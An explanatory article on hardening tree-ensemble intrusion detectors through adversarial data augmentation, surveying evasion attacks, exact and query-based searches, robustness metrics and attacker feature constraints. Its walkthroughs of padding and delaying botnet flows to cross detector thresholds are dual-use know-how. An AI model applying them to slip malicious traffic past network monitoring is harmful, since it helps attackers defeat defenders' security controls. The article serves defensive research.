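# Adversarial training by data augmentation for tree-ensemble classifiers

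## Tree ensembles, evasion and the purpose of augmentation

Adversarial training by data augmentation is a way to make a classifier harder to fool. The developer copies malicious examples from the training data, alters the copies as an attacker might, keeps them labeled "malicious", and trains the model on the enlarged set. Security researchers apply the method to tree ensembles, classifiers that combine the outputs of many decision trees.

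Tree ensembles matter in security because much security data is tabular. In network intrusion detection, each row is usually a flow, a summary of one connection between two machines, and each column is a feature of that connection, such as its duration, the bytes sent or the number of packets. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, describes tree ensembles as still the strongest and most widely used option for such data.

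### How tree ensembles classify

A decision tree classifies an input through a series of comparisons, each between one feature and a fixed threshold. The first comparison might be whether a network flow has at most 350 outgoing bytes. Flows that do go left and the others go right. Further comparisons follow on either side until the flow reaches a leaf, which holds the prediction, commonly the share of malicious examples among the training data that reached it.

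Training consists of choosing the comparisons. *Decision Trees*, a page in the documentation of the Python library scikit-learn, describes the standard procedure. At each node, the algorithm tries every midpoint between neighbouring values of each available feature in the training data. It keeps the split that makes the two groups as pure as possible. A common measure is the Gini impurity, the sum over classes of p(1 − p), where p is the share of the group that belongs to the class. A group with a single class scores 0, and an even mixture of two classes scores 0.5. The algorithm averages the two groups' scores, weighted by size, and picks the split with the lowest average. It then repeats the search inside each group until it reaches a limit such as a maximum depth.

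Suppose the training data contain eight flows. Four come from a botnet, a set of infected machines under an attacker's control, and have 290, 300, 310 and 320 outgoing bytes. The other four are benign and have 380, 420, 500 and 900. A threshold of 315 leaves one botnet flow among the benign ones, for an average impurity of 0.2. A threshold of 350 separates the classes completely and has an impurity of 0, so the algorithm selects it. The boundary is at 350 only because that is the midpoint between 320 and 380, the closest training flows on either side. The prediction is a step function, so the tree classifies flows of 290 and 350 bytes as botnet traffic and a flow of 351 bytes as benign.

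Single trees are unstable, since a small change in the data can produce a quite different tree. The random forest, introduced under that name in *Random Forests* (Breiman, 2001), reduces this problem by growing many trees with some randomness in each. Every tree gets its own training set, drawn with replacement from the original, so some examples appear several times and about a third do not appear at all. At each node, the algorithm considers only a small random subset of the features. In Breiman's version, each tree casts one vote and the majority decides, while the implementation in scikit-learn's *Ensembles* averages the trees' probabilities.

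Averaging works because the trees make different mistakes, which partly cancel. Breiman proved an upper bound on a forest's error of ρ(1 − s²)/s², where s measures the accuracy of the individual trees and ρ is the average correlation between them. The bound applies to inputs drawn from the same distribution as the training data. An attacker who changes a feature on which many of the trees split can push those trees towards the same mistake, so averaging cancels much less of the error.

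Gradient boosting, which goes back to *Greedy function approximation* (Friedman, 2001), builds its trees in sequence. The model's score for an input is the sum of the outputs of all trees so far, and a fixed function converts that score into a probability. Each new tree fits the remaining errors. With the usual loss function for two classes, the target for each training example is its true label (1 for malicious, 0 for benign) minus the current predicted probability. A malicious flow with a predicted probability of 0.3 therefore has a target of 0.7, and one with a predicted probability of 0.95 has a target of 0.05. The algorithm scales the new tree's output by a small factor, the learning rate, adds it to the sum and recomputes the errors. Boosted trees are typically shallow, whereas the trees in a forest are deep. XGBoost and LightGBM are widely used implementations of boosting.

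*Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2016) describes both kinds of ensemble as a sum of leaf values, f(x), with the label depending on whether f(x) exceeds a cut-off. To change the label in either kind, an attacker has to move the input across enough thresholds, in enough trees, to push the sum past the cut-off.

### Evasion attacks

An evasion attack alters an input after training so that the model mislabels it, usually classifying a malicious input as benign. The altered input is called an adversarial example. A poisoning attack instead inserts or removes training examples before training.

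In *Hardening Random Forest Cyber Detectors Against Adversarial Attacks*, Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues (2019) considered an attacker who already controls bots inside a company's network and wants to hide their messages to an outside command server. The attacker cannot query the detector and does not know its features, but can make the bots wait a little longer or pad their messages with junk data without affecting how they work. If a bot's flows each carry 320 outgoing bytes, adding 31 bytes of junk to each brings them to 351, and the toy tree above classifies them as benign.

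Apruzzese and colleagues trained a separate random forest for each of six botnet families in CTU-13, a collection of traffic captured at the Czech Technical University in Prague. They then increased the duration, outgoing bytes, incoming bytes and packet count of the malicious test flows, individually and in every combination. The increases came in nine fixed steps, from one unit up to 120 seconds, 1,024 bytes and 100 packets. The forests detected 96.8% of the malicious traffic on average before these changes and 25.7% after them.

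Other experiments have produced both worse and far better results. In *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026), a random forest's accuracy dropped from 99.98% on clean traffic to 27% under small alterations. Zaro, however, found that an undefended forest and an undefended XGBoost model each still detected 99.7% of attack flows after alterations that could roughly double a typical feature. The studies used different data and attacks, and they also differed in how much the attacker could change. Zaro held 40 of the 82 features fixed, including those that describe the victim's replies. An ensemble that can rely on features the attacker cannot change may hardly need a defence.

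### Measuring detection

Four counts describe a detector's performance on a test set. The invented figures below are for 10,000 flows, of which 500 are malicious.

| | Flagged as malicious | Labelled benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious flows | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Benign flows | 50 | 9,450 | 9,500 |

Recall, also known as the detection rate, is the share of malicious flows that the detector flags (400/500, or 80%). Precision is the share of flagged flows that are malicious (400/450, or 88.9%). The false positive rate is the share of benign flows that the detector flags (50/9,500, or 0.53%). The F1-score is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), or 84.2% here. It is closer to the lower of precision and recall, so a detector with good precision but poor recall cannot have a high F1-score.

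Accuracy, the share of all flows with the correct label, is 98.5%. If the attacker pads every malicious flow so that all 500 pass as benign, recall drops to zero, but accuracy falls only to 94.5% because the detector still labels the 9,450 benign flows correctly. The false positive rate stays the same because the benign traffic has not changed.

In *An Adversarial Robustness Benchmark for Enterprise Network Intrusion Detection*, Vitorino, Silva and colleagues (2024) attacked a random forest trained on HIKARI, a dataset of network traffic recorded in 2021. Recall fell from 71.84% to 0.01%, but accuracy fell only from 98.34% to 94.14%. About 94.15% of the flows in HIKARI are benign, so labelling every flow benign would have given about the same accuracy. Accuracy alone is therefore close to useless for judging robustness on data this imbalanced.

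The imbalance also means that even a small false positive rate matters. The largest capture in CTU-13 contains about 4.68 million benign flows and 26,822 malicious ones, recorded over 67 hours. A false positive rate of 1% would produce nearly 47,000 false alarms, or about 700 an hour, and precision would be at most 36% even if the detector caught every malicious flow.

Lowering the cut-off on a model's score catches more attacks but produces more false positives, so a difference in recall between two detectors may be due only to different cut-offs. Zaro therefore sets each model's cut-off to give a false positive rate of 1% on benign flows set aside for this purpose, then compares recall. Many of the older experiments instead report recall, precision and the false positive rate at the software's default cut-off, so the reader has to look at all three.

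Clean performance means these measures on unaltered data. Robustness is usually measured by recall on adversarial examples, which is meaningful only when reported with the limit on how far the attacker could alter the inputs.

### Measuring the size of an alteration

Researchers state that limit as a perturbation budget, the largest alteration they assume the attacker can make. Four measures of size are common. Take a flow with four features, rescaled to comparable units, and an altered version of it:

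- original: (2, 5, 1, 7)
- altered: (2, 8, 1, 11)

The changes are 0, 3, 0 and 4.

| Measure | Definition | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | number of features changed | 2 |
| L1 | sum of the absolute changes | 3 + 4 = 7 |
| L2 | square root of the sum of squared changes | √(9 + 16) = 5 |
| L-infinity | largest single change | 4 |

A budget of 4 would allow this alteration under L-infinity but forbid it under L1 or L2. Kantchelian and colleagues point out that the measures also favour different attacks. An L0 budget permits changes of any size to a few features, while an L-infinity budget permits small changes to every feature at once. With an L0 budget of 1, a bot could add a megabyte of junk as long as no other feature changed.

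Budgets also depend on how features are scaled, so two papers that both report an L-infinity budget of 0.2 may allow very different attacks. In raw units, a change of 10 could mean ten bytes, which is trivial, or ten seconds, which may not be. Zaro therefore measures L-infinity after taking logarithms and standardising each feature. It also converts the budgets back to raw units, where 0.2 lets the attacker multiply the typical modifiable feature by about 1.9, and 0.5 by about 5.

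### The defence and its two claims

Augmentation has three steps:

1. Alter copies of malicious training examples, within limits that keep the attack working.
2. Keep the label "malicious" on the copies and add them to the training set.
3. Retrain the model on the combined data.

The number of copies varies widely. Vitorino and colleagues made one altered copy of each malicious example. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026), the copies amounted to 25% of the original training set and came from a search for inputs that the model misclassifies. Apruzzese and colleagues, who compared retraining with their own defence, added 10% of the adversarial examples they had generated. All three studies used one-off augmentation, adding the copies once, before training the final model. Kantchelian and colleagues instead generated new adversarial examples at every round of gradient boosting, a procedure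 they named adversarial boosting.

Supporters of augmentation claim that it increases robustness, meaning that the retrained model detects more adversarial examples than the original did, and that it does not reduce performance on clean data. Kantchelian and colleagues made both claims in 2016 for boosted trees that recognise handwritten digits, and Vitorino and colleagues concluded the same for four kinds of tree ensemble on network traffic.

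In the botnet experiment, retraining improved robustness, nearly doubling average recall on altered flows from 25.7% to 49.9%, although about half of the altered flows still went undetected. Recall on unaltered flows hardly changed, from 96.8% to 97.0%. But Apruzzese and colleagues report only recall for the retrained forests, and a detector can maintain its recall while raising more false alarms.

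The claim about clean performance looks weaker in the benchmark by Vitorino and colleagues, at least on CICIDS2017, a widely used dataset of simulated attacks on an office network. Augmentation raised the random forest's recall under adversarial attack from 0.01% to 74.12%. On unaltered traffic, it reduced the false positive rate from 2.76% to 0.18%, but it also reduced recall from 88.59% to 74.30% and the F1-score from 89.65% to 84.96%.

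## Finding inputs that evade a tree ensemble

Augmentation needs altered inputs to add to the training data, and a test of the retrained model needs an attack. Both require a search for inputs that the model mislabels. Kantchelian and colleagues define the optimal evasion problem as the search for the closest such input. Given a classifier c, an input x and a distance d:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to c(x′) ≠ c(x)

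The distance from x to the solution x′ is the smallest perturbation budget that lets an attacker succeed on x. Many attacks address the easier problem of finding any misclassified input within a fixed budget.

Suppose an ensemble has two trees. Tree A outputs +1 if a flow has fewer than 165 bytes and −1 otherwise. Tree B outputs +0.5 if the flow lasts less than 10 seconds and −0.5 otherwise. The ensemble classifies the flow as malicious if the sum of the two outputs is positive.

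| | Under 10 seconds | 10 seconds or more |
|---|---|---|
| Under 165 bytes | 1.5 (malicious) | 0.5 (malicious) |
| 165 bytes or more | −0.5 (benign) | −1.5 (benign) |

A malicious flow of 130 bytes and 4 seconds scores 1.5. Padding it with 35 bytes lowers the score to −0.5, so the ensemble labels it benign. Making the flow last longer without padding it lowers the score to 0.5 but never changes the label. The solution is a flow of 165 bytes and 4 seconds.

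### Why gradients do not help

Most attacks on neural networks follow the gradient, the rate at which the model's score changes as each feature changes. A network's score usually varies smoothly, so the gradient at x shows which small changes would lower the score fastest.

The score of a tree ensemble is piecewise constant, so its gradient is zero everywhere except at the thresholds, where the score jumps and no gradient exists. In the example, the score is 1.5 at 129, 130 and 131 bytes. The attacker cannot tell from the zero gradient that there is a threshold 35 bytes away, or in which direction it lies.

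One workaround is to train a neural network on similar data, use its gradients to alter inputs, and test those inputs on the trees. Zaro did this, and the random forest and XGBoost detected about 99.9% or more of the attack flows, even at the largest budget. This result alone is weak evidence of robustness, because the alterations were aimed at a different model.

### Why the problem is hard

An attacker who knows the trees could instead check every combination of one leaf from each tree. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of trees. A hundred trees with eight leaves each have 8¹⁰⁰ combinations, about 2 × 10⁹⁰, although many are impossible because their leaves have conflicting conditions.

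Kantchelian and colleagues proved that no algorithm can solve the problem quickly for every ensemble unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Their proof converts a known hard problem, 3-SAT, into an ensemble. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or not b or c", and the task is to find true/false values that satisfy all of them. The conversion has three steps:

1. Represent each variable by a feature, where a value above 0.5 means true.
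2. Turn each clause into a tree that tests its three variables. Exactly one leaf corresponds to the clause being false. For "a or not b or c", it is the leaf for a false, b true and c false.
3. Give that leaf the value −m, where m is the number of clauses, and give every other leaf the value +1.

With 13 clauses, an input that satisfies all of them scores 13. An input that breaks one clause scores 12 − 13 = −1, and breaking more clauses lowers the score further. So an input with a positive score exists exactly when the formula has a solution. Finding an input with the other label at any distance is therefore as hard as 3-SAT, and finding the closest one is at least as hard.

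This is a worst-case result, and ensembles trained on real data may be much easier to evade. *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2020) points to exact algorithms that are always fast for some special cases, namely single trees and boosted trees with only one split each.

### The exact method

Kantchelian and colleagues solve the problem exactly by rewriting it as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. General-purpose solvers for such programs already exist, so the main task is translating the problem into this form.

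The program has a predicate variable for each distinct comparison in the ensemble. In the two-tree example, p₁ is 1 if x′ has fewer than 165 bytes and 0 otherwise, and p₂ is 1 if x′ lasts less than 10 seconds. There is also a leaf variable for each leaf, which is 1 if x′ reaches that leaf. Let a₊ and a₋ stand for the leaves of tree A with values +1 and −1, and b₊ and b₋ for the leaves of tree B with values +0.5 and −0.5. The constraints are:

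- a₊ + a₋ = 1 and b₊ + b₋ = 1, so that x′ reaches one leaf in each tree
- a₊ = p₁ and b₊ = p₂, so that the leaves agree with the comparisons
- a₊ − a₋ + 0.5b₊ − 0.5b₋ ≤ 0, so that the score is no longer positive

Larger ensembles need two more kinds of constraint. If a third tree tested whether the flow had fewer than 200 bytes, with predicate variable p₃, the program would include p₁ ≤ p₃, because a flow with fewer than 165 bytes also has fewer than 200. In deeper trees, each comparison below the root has two inequalities that force its predicate variable to 1 if x′ reaches a leaf on the "true" side and to 0 if x′ reaches a leaf on the "false" side. If x′ doesn't reach the comparison, these inequalities don't restrict the variable.

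The objective measures the distance from x. The original flow has p₁ = p₂ = 1. Changing p₁ to 0 requires 35 more bytes, and changing p₂ to 0 requires 6 more seconds. If one byte counts as much as one second, the L1 distance is

35(1 − p₁) + 6(1 − p₂)

For L0, both coefficients become 1. For L2, the program minimises the squared distance, with coefficients 35² and 6². For L-infinity, it adds one variable that must be at least as large as each feature's change, and minimises that variable.

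With two predicate variables there are only four cases to compare:

| p₁ | p₂ | Score | L1 distance | Evades? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 6 | no |
| 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 35 | yes |
| 0 | 0 | −1.5 | 41 | yes |

The evading case that requires the smallest change is p₁ = 0 and p₂ = 1, which gives the flow of 165 bytes and 4 seconds. The program can work with comparisons alone because every value between two neighbouring thresholds leads to the same prediction. The best x′ therefore leaves each feature unchanged or moves it just far enough to cross a threshold.

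A real ensemble has too many cases to list. The solver fixes some of the variables, calculates a lower bound on the distance for all the remaining cases, and discards them together if none can beat the best solution so far. When it finishes, it has proved that no closer evasion exists. The program's size grows in proportion to the ensemble, but the solving time can grow much faster.

Kantchelian and colleagues used the method on models that distinguish handwritten 2s from 6s. Their boosted trees and random forest misclassified only 0.25% and 0.20% of the test images. Yet on 100 images that every model classified correctly, the two ensembles took smaller alterations to evade than the other five models did, under all four distance measures. The comparison somewhat favours two of those five, a neural network and a support vector machine, because the researchers had only approximate attacks for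 them, which may have missed smaller alterations.

### Faster searches that use the trees

Kantchelian and colleagues also developed an approximate search that tries to change as few features as possible. In each round, it changes the single feature that can move the score furthest towards the other label, and it stops when the label flips. In the example, changing the bytes can lower the score by 2 and changing the duration can lower it by 1, so the search changes the bytes, which flips the label in one round.

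Finding the best change to a single feature is the slow step. Symbolic prediction does this in one pass through each tree. Trying a value on each side of every threshold would instead mean running the whole ensemble each time, which is very slow with thousands of trees. Symbolic prediction follows every branch that the input could reach by changing at most one feature, and abandons a branch as soon as it would require changing two. At each leaf it records which feature had to change, the range of values that leads there and the effect on that tree's output. It then adds up these effects across the trees to find the best feature and the best range for it. The running time is roughly proportional to the size of the ensemble, so it is practical to generate new examples at every round of boosting.

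This search considers one feature at a time, so a single round misses the leaves that can be reached only by changing two features together.

The leaf-based attack by Zhang and colleagues can take such steps. It describes an input by the combination of leaves that it reaches, one per tree. Two combinations are neighbours if they differ in one tree. The attack starts from an input that the model already mislabels and moves towards the original:

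1. List the neighbouring combinations that some real input could reach.
2. Keep those that the model still mislabels.
3. Move to the one that lies closest to the original input.
4. Stop when no neighbour is closer.

Suppose the attack on the two-tree ensemble starts from a flow of 400 bytes and 30 seconds. That flow reaches the −1 leaf of tree A and the −0.5 leaf of tree B. The closest point with the same leaves is 165 bytes and 10 seconds, at an L1 distance of 41. Switching tree A's leaf would return the classification to malicious, while switching tree B's leaf keeps it benign and reduces the distance to 35. No neighbour improves on that, and in this case the result is optimal.

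In general, the attack can stop at a combination that is better than all its neighbours but not the best overall. Zhang and colleagues reduced this risk by starting from 20 random points. They also tested a version that changes only one feature at a time. On boosted trees trained on MNIST (images of handwritten digits), it needed an average L2 change of 0.229, compared with 0.108 for the leaf-based attack.

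The researchers then compared the leaf-based attack with the exact method on nine datasets. The table gives L-infinity results for boosted trees on the five largest. A ratio of 1 means that the attack matched the optimum on average.

| Dataset | Features | Distance ÷ optimum | Time per input, leaf-based | Time per input, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 784 | 2.07 | 0.24 s | 375 s |
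| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 784 | 2.15 | 0.37 s | 15 min |
| webspam (web pages) | 254 | 1.25 | 0.05 s | 27.5 s |
| covtype (forest cover) | 54 | 1.14 | 0.04 s | 10 min |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 28 | 1.00 | 0.04 s | 52 min |

The attack came close to the optimum on tabular datasets with a few dozen features, a size typical of network flow data. On the two image datasets, it made the models look about twice as robust as they were. It did better on random forests, where its average L2 distance was within 7% of the optimum on all nine datasets.

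### Attacks that only query the model

The searches above need a copy of the trees, but an outside attacker may only be able to submit inputs and observe the model's output, which may be a score or just a label. Three well-known attacks work with this kind of access. Researchers developed them for neural networks that classify images, and others have since used them on tree ensembles.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, estimate the gradient from the model's scores. For each feature, the attack submits two inputs that differ from x by a tiny amount h in opposite directions, and calculates

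(f(x + h) − f(x − h)) / 2h

where f is a loss derived from the scores. The researchers set h to 0.0001. Estimating the whole gradient for a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels would take 536,406 queries, so ZOO picks features at random and updates a few at a time.

The ZOO paper suggests that its attack could in principle work on other classifiers that output scores. But its gradient estimate is useful only if a tiny step changes the score. In the two-tree example, flows of 129.9999 and 130.0001 bytes both score 1.5, so the estimated gradient is zero. It is still zero at 164 bytes, one byte short of the threshold.

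*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) also uses scores but does not estimate a gradient. It starts by moving every pixel value up or down by the full budget. It then repeatedly picks a random square of the image, shifts its values to the upper or lower limit and keeps the change if it reduces the model's margin in favour of the correct label. Squares suit image networks because these networks process neighbouring pixels together. The columns of a table have no spatial layout, so a "square" there is only an arbitrary group of features.

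Square Attack's large steps make it suitable for trees. With a budget of 50 bytes, it would try the example flow at 80 and 180 bytes, and 180 is past the threshold. But large steps can miss an evasion. If the ensemble labelled only flows of 165 to 175 bytes as benign, an attack that tried only 80 and 180 would fail.

HopSkipJump needs only the predicted label. In *HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019), Chen, Jordan and Wainwright describe a loop with three steps:

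1. Take an input that the model already mislabels and search along the line between it and the original. Halving the interval repeatedly locates the point where the label changes.
2. Try small random steps around that point. Average the directions of the steps, counting those that evade as positive and the others as negative. The average points roughly straight across the boundary.
3. Move in that direction, then return to step 1.

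Starting again from 400 bytes and 30 seconds, the first search reaches the boundary at 165 bytes and about 7.4 seconds. Random steps evade the classifier when they add bytes but not when they remove them, so the average direction is towards more bytes. Repeating the loop brings the duration back towards 4 seconds.

HopSkipJump can therefore work on trees, because it takes its tiny steps at the boundary, where they do change the label. However, its mathematical analysis assumes a smooth boundary, and a tree ensemble's boundary consists of flat faces and sharp corners. An attack that follows the boundary can get stuck at a corner. In Zhang and colleagues' MNIST experiments on boosted trees, HopSkipJump's changes to the inputs were on average 8.36 times the optimal size, compared with 2.07 times for the leaf-based attack.

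### How the choice of attack changes the result

In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, published in July 2026, Rajhans and Khawarey ran all three attacks on random forests and XGBoost models. They summarised the results with a Robustness Index, the average accuracy under attack over a range of budgets:

RI = (1/ε_max) ∫ Acc(ε) dε, from ε = 0 to ε_max

Acc(ε) is the accuracy when the attacker has an L-infinity budget of ε. The largest budget, ε_max, was 0.3 times each feature's standard deviation. The researchers measured accuracy at ten budgets from 0 to 0.3 and joined the points with straight lines to approximate the integral. For example, if accuracy fell in a straight line from 100% at a budget of zero to 20% at the largest budget, the index would be 0.6.

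The four datasets cover phishing web addresses (Phishing), general network traffic (UNSW-NB15), traffic from internet-connected devices (NF-ToN-IoT) and encrypted traffic (HIKARI).

| Dataset | Model | Clean accuracy | RI, ZOO | RI, HopSkipJump | RI, Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Random forest | 0.977 | 0.915 | 0.805 | 0.793 |
| Phishing | XGBoost | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.653 | 0.362 |
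| UNSW-NB15 | Random forest | 0.964 | 0.806 | 0.844 | 0.184 |
| UNSW-NB15 | XGBoost | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.806 | 0.299 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.679 | 0.517 | 0.482 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | XGBoost | 0.998 | 0.973 | 0.516 | 0.460 |
| HIKARI | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.654 | 0.619 | 0.492 |
| HIKARI | XGBoost | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.894 | 0.438 |

On the phishing data, XGBoost's index was 0.980 under ZOO, almost the same as its clean accuracy of 0.981, but 0.362 under Square Attack. Half of the examples in this dataset are benign, so an index that low is possible only if the attack also made the model mislabel benign addresses as phishing. The index is therefore not directly comparable with recall on altered malicious inputs.

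Rajhans and Khawarey attribute the difference to the flat regions between XGBoost's thresholds. ZOO's gradient estimates are close to zero there, so it moves in an essentially random direction. Square Attack only checks whether a large change lowered the score. ZOO did better against random forests, which the researchers attribute to the smoother surface produced by averaging many trees. A forest is still piecewise constant, but the trees in the phishing-data forests could be twice as deep as the XGBoost trees (12 levels against 6), which probably gave the forests more thresholds and smaller steps.

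A larger query budget does not explain Square Attack's success. It used 150 queries per input, while ZOO used 20 × (d + 1) at each budget, where d is the number of features, or 980 for the 48 phishing features. HopSkipJump ran for 8 iterations with 20 random steps in each. Giving ZOO more steps also made little difference in one test on the phishing data, where an increase from 20 to 200 left XGBoost's index at 0.920 and lowered the forest's from 0.843 to 0.820. XGBoost on UNSW-NB15 was a partial exception. Its index fell from 0.964 to 0.852 when ZOO could probe more of the features.

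The samples were small, with 300 test examples for ZOO and Square Attack and 120 for HopSkipJump. The indices in the table come from single runs, but Rajhans and Khawarey repeated the comparison between ZOO and Square Attack on XGBoost with five random seeds. The gap between the two indices averaged 0.575 on the phishing data, with a standard deviation of 0.029. On the other three datasets it averaged between 0.534 and 0.541, with standard deviations of at most 0.035. The gap is too large and consistent to be due to sampling.

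The choice of attack affects which model looks safer. Under ZOO, XGBoost appears more robust than the random forest on all four datasets. Under Square Attack, it is less robust on three of them, although only narrowly on NF-ToN-IoT. A developer who tested with ZOO alone could choose the more vulnerable model, or conclude that it needed no defence. Similarly, if an attack hardly worked on the original model, a retrained model's resistance to it is not evidence that augmentation helped.

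### When a failed search is evidence

A successful attack proves that a model is vulnerable to that alteration, but an attack may fail only because the search was poor. The robustness measured with Square Attack is therefore an upper limit, and a better search could lower it.

Exact methods can also prove robustness, if they finish. *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* (Cascioli, Devos and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three outcomes for a given input and budget: the search finds an adversarial example, proves that none exists, or runs out of time. Only the second outcome shows that the model is robust on that input.

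Their own work speeds up these searches by using the fact that only a few features change often across a model's adversarial examples. In 10,000 adversarial examples for each of two models, fewer than 10% of the features changed in more than 5% of the examples. Their method identifies the features that change often, holds the others fixed and removes the branches that can no longer be reached. Any adversarial example for this smaller ensemble also works on the full one. If the smaller search fails, the method runs the full search, because an adversarial example that changes a fixed feature might still exist. These shortcuts made two existing search methods 7.7 times faster on average and up to 35 times faster.

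If the attacker cannot change the features held fixed, a proof that no evasion exists is a guarantee against that attacker. Zaro used the program of Kantchelian and colleagues this way, allowing changes only to the features that the attacker was assumed to control. The search covered up to 200 flows from each attack family in each of five runs. At a budget of 0.2, the solver proved that no evasion existed for at least 99.8% of flows against the random forest and for 100.0%, after rounding, against XGBoost. At 0.5, the figures were at least 98.8% and 99.3%. Over all the runs, the solver found 55 evasions and left 49 flows undecided.

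Zaro first tried a query-based attack that moves each feature to either end of its allowed range. This attack can miss useful values between two thresholds, so Zaro added a search that tries values on both sides of each threshold within the range. That search gave the 99.7% detection rates mentioned earlier. The exact results confirm that these simpler attacks missed very little, which the attacks alone could not have shown.

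These results are consistent with the low scores under Square Attack. Rajhans and Khawarey let every feature change independently, without checking whether real traffic or a real web address could have the resulting values. Zaro suspects, but has not tested, that many of the trees' splits use the features held fixed.

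## Which features an attacker can change

Altered copies are useful training examples only if an attacker could produce something like them. A bot's operator can pad messages with junk data, but cannot create a network flow with a negative duration or two destination ports. Anyone generating copies must therefore decide which features may change, by how much, and which other features must change with them.

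### Modifiable, fixed and derived features

The attacker can change a modifiable feature without breaking the attack, but not a fixed one. A derived feature is computed from other features, so it changes when they do. In flow data, the number of outgoing bytes is usually modifiable, the protocol is usually fixed, and bytes per second is derived from the byte count and the duration.

Other papers sort features into similar groups under different names. *Probabilistic Robustness-driven Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Explainability* (2026) divides them into "modified", "unmodified" and "related" features, and recalculates the related ones after each change. *A Novel and Practical Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) describes an older scheme with a fourth group, for features that are extremely difficult to modify. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration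 and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) instead groups features by who controls them. Its middle group contains statistics that an attacker can influence only by repeating some behaviour over many flows.

Which group a feature belongs in depends on what the attacker controls. Zaro assumes an attacker who controls what its own computer sends and when, but not how the victim answers. The 42 modifiable features therefore describe properties such as the size, number and timing of outgoing packets. The botnet study by Apruzzese and colleagues treats incoming bytes as modifiable, which is reasonable there because the attacker also runs the command server that the bot communicates with.

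Some differences are harder to explain by the attacker's position. Zaro treats the TCP flags, which open, maintain and close a connection, as fixed, whereas *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* treats the sender's flag totals as directly controllable. There is no standard list of features an attacker can change, so two defences tested on the same traffic may be designed for different attackers.

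### Three kinds of constraint

The new values also have to be possible, both separately and together. Constraints on them fall into three kinds:

- **Limits on one feature.** A packet count is a whole number and a duration cannot be negative.
- **Relations between features.** The shortest gap between two packets cannot exceed the longest gap.
- **Requirements of the attack class.** The altered flow must still do the damage that the attacker intends.

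*Realistic Adversarial Machine Learning to improve Network Intrusion Detection* (Vitorino, 2023) gives the example of Slowloris, an attack that ties up a web server by opening many connections and keeping them open as long as possible. In the example, the gaps between packets range from 20 to 30 seconds, and the server closes any connection that is idle for more than 30 seconds.

| Shortest gap | Longest gap | Result |
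|---|---|---|
| 20 s | 30 s | original attack flow |
| 22 s | 28 s | still a working attack |
| 18 s | 32 s | possible traffic, but the server closes the connection |
| 26 s | 24 s | impossible |

A model might label all three altered flows benign, but only the flow with gaps of 22 to 28 seconds would help an attacker. Vitorino calls a record valid if it could exist on a real network and coherent if it also fits its attack class. The flow with gaps of 18 to 32 seconds is valid but not coherent.

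Simple repairs can enforce many of the constraints. After each alteration, Zaro clipped values to the range in the training data, rounded features that must be whole numbers, and put each minimum, mean and maximum in ascending order. In a separate version of the experiment, Zaro also enforced exact identities between features.

A generator has to recalculate derived features last, after every other change. *Probabilistic Robustness-driven Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Explainability* recalculates the related features and then shrinks the alteration to fit an L2 budget, which can break the relations again. Suppose a flow carries 1,000 bytes in 10 seconds, or 100 bytes per second. Doubling the duration gives 20 seconds and 50 bytes per second. Halving both changes to fit the budget gives 15 seconds and 75 bytes per second, but 1,000 bytes in 15 seconds is 66.7 bytes per second.

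### Changes in one direction

Attackers can often move a feature in only one direction. A bot can add junk bytes to a message, but removing bytes might delete part of a command. It can wait before sending, but it cannot make a slow network faster. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) gives a similar example from software, where an attacker may be able to add calls to system functions but not remove existing ones.

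If an attacker can only increase a feature, only the thresholds above its current value matter. For example, if a tree labels flows under 100 bytes benign, a bot cannot get a 130-byte flow below that threshold by padding it. Adding copies of the flow with fewer bytes to the training data would train the model against an attack the bot cannot carry out.

Derived features can still increase or decrease. A bot that only adds time and bytes can lower its bytes per second, because a longer duration increases the denominator.

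### The botnet generator

Apruzzese and colleagues use only additions. Their forests have 20 features, which fit the three groups as follows:

| Group | Features |
|---|---|
| Modifiable (4) | duration, outgoing bytes, incoming bytes, total packets |
| Derived (5) | total bytes, bytes per second, bytes per packet, packets per second, ratio of outgoing to incoming bytes |
| Fixed (11) | address type, port, port type and type of service at each end; direction; connection state; protocol |

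The generator alters the four modifiable features in all 15 possible combinations: four single features, six pairs, four triples and all four together. For each combination, it uses nine steps of increasing size.

| Step | Duration (s) | Outgoing or incoming bytes | Packets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| 3 | +5 | +8 | +5 |
| 4 | +10 | +16 | +10 |
| 5 | +15 | +64 | +15 |
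| 6 | +30 | +128 | +20 |
| 7 | +45 | +256 | +30 |
| 8 | +60 | +512 | +50 |
| 9 | +120 | +1,024 | +100 |

For a given group and step, the generator copies each malicious flow, adds the listed amount to every feature in the group, and then updates the derived features. With six botnet families, this produces 15 × 9 × 6 = 810 altered datasets. The generator never queries the detector, so only some copies evade it.

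The researchers chose the exact amounts arbitrarily but kept them small. Other defences might flag larger increases as abnormal, and adding more than 120 seconds might make a flow longer than the monitoring software can record.

Take an invented flow and apply step 6 to the group that contains duration and outgoing bytes:

| Feature | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | 10 s | 40 s |
| Outgoing bytes | 320 | 448 |
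| Incoming bytes | 480 | 480 |
| Packets | 8 | 8 |
| Total bytes | 800 | 928 |
| Bytes per second | 80 | 23.2 |
| Bytes per packet | 100 | 116 |
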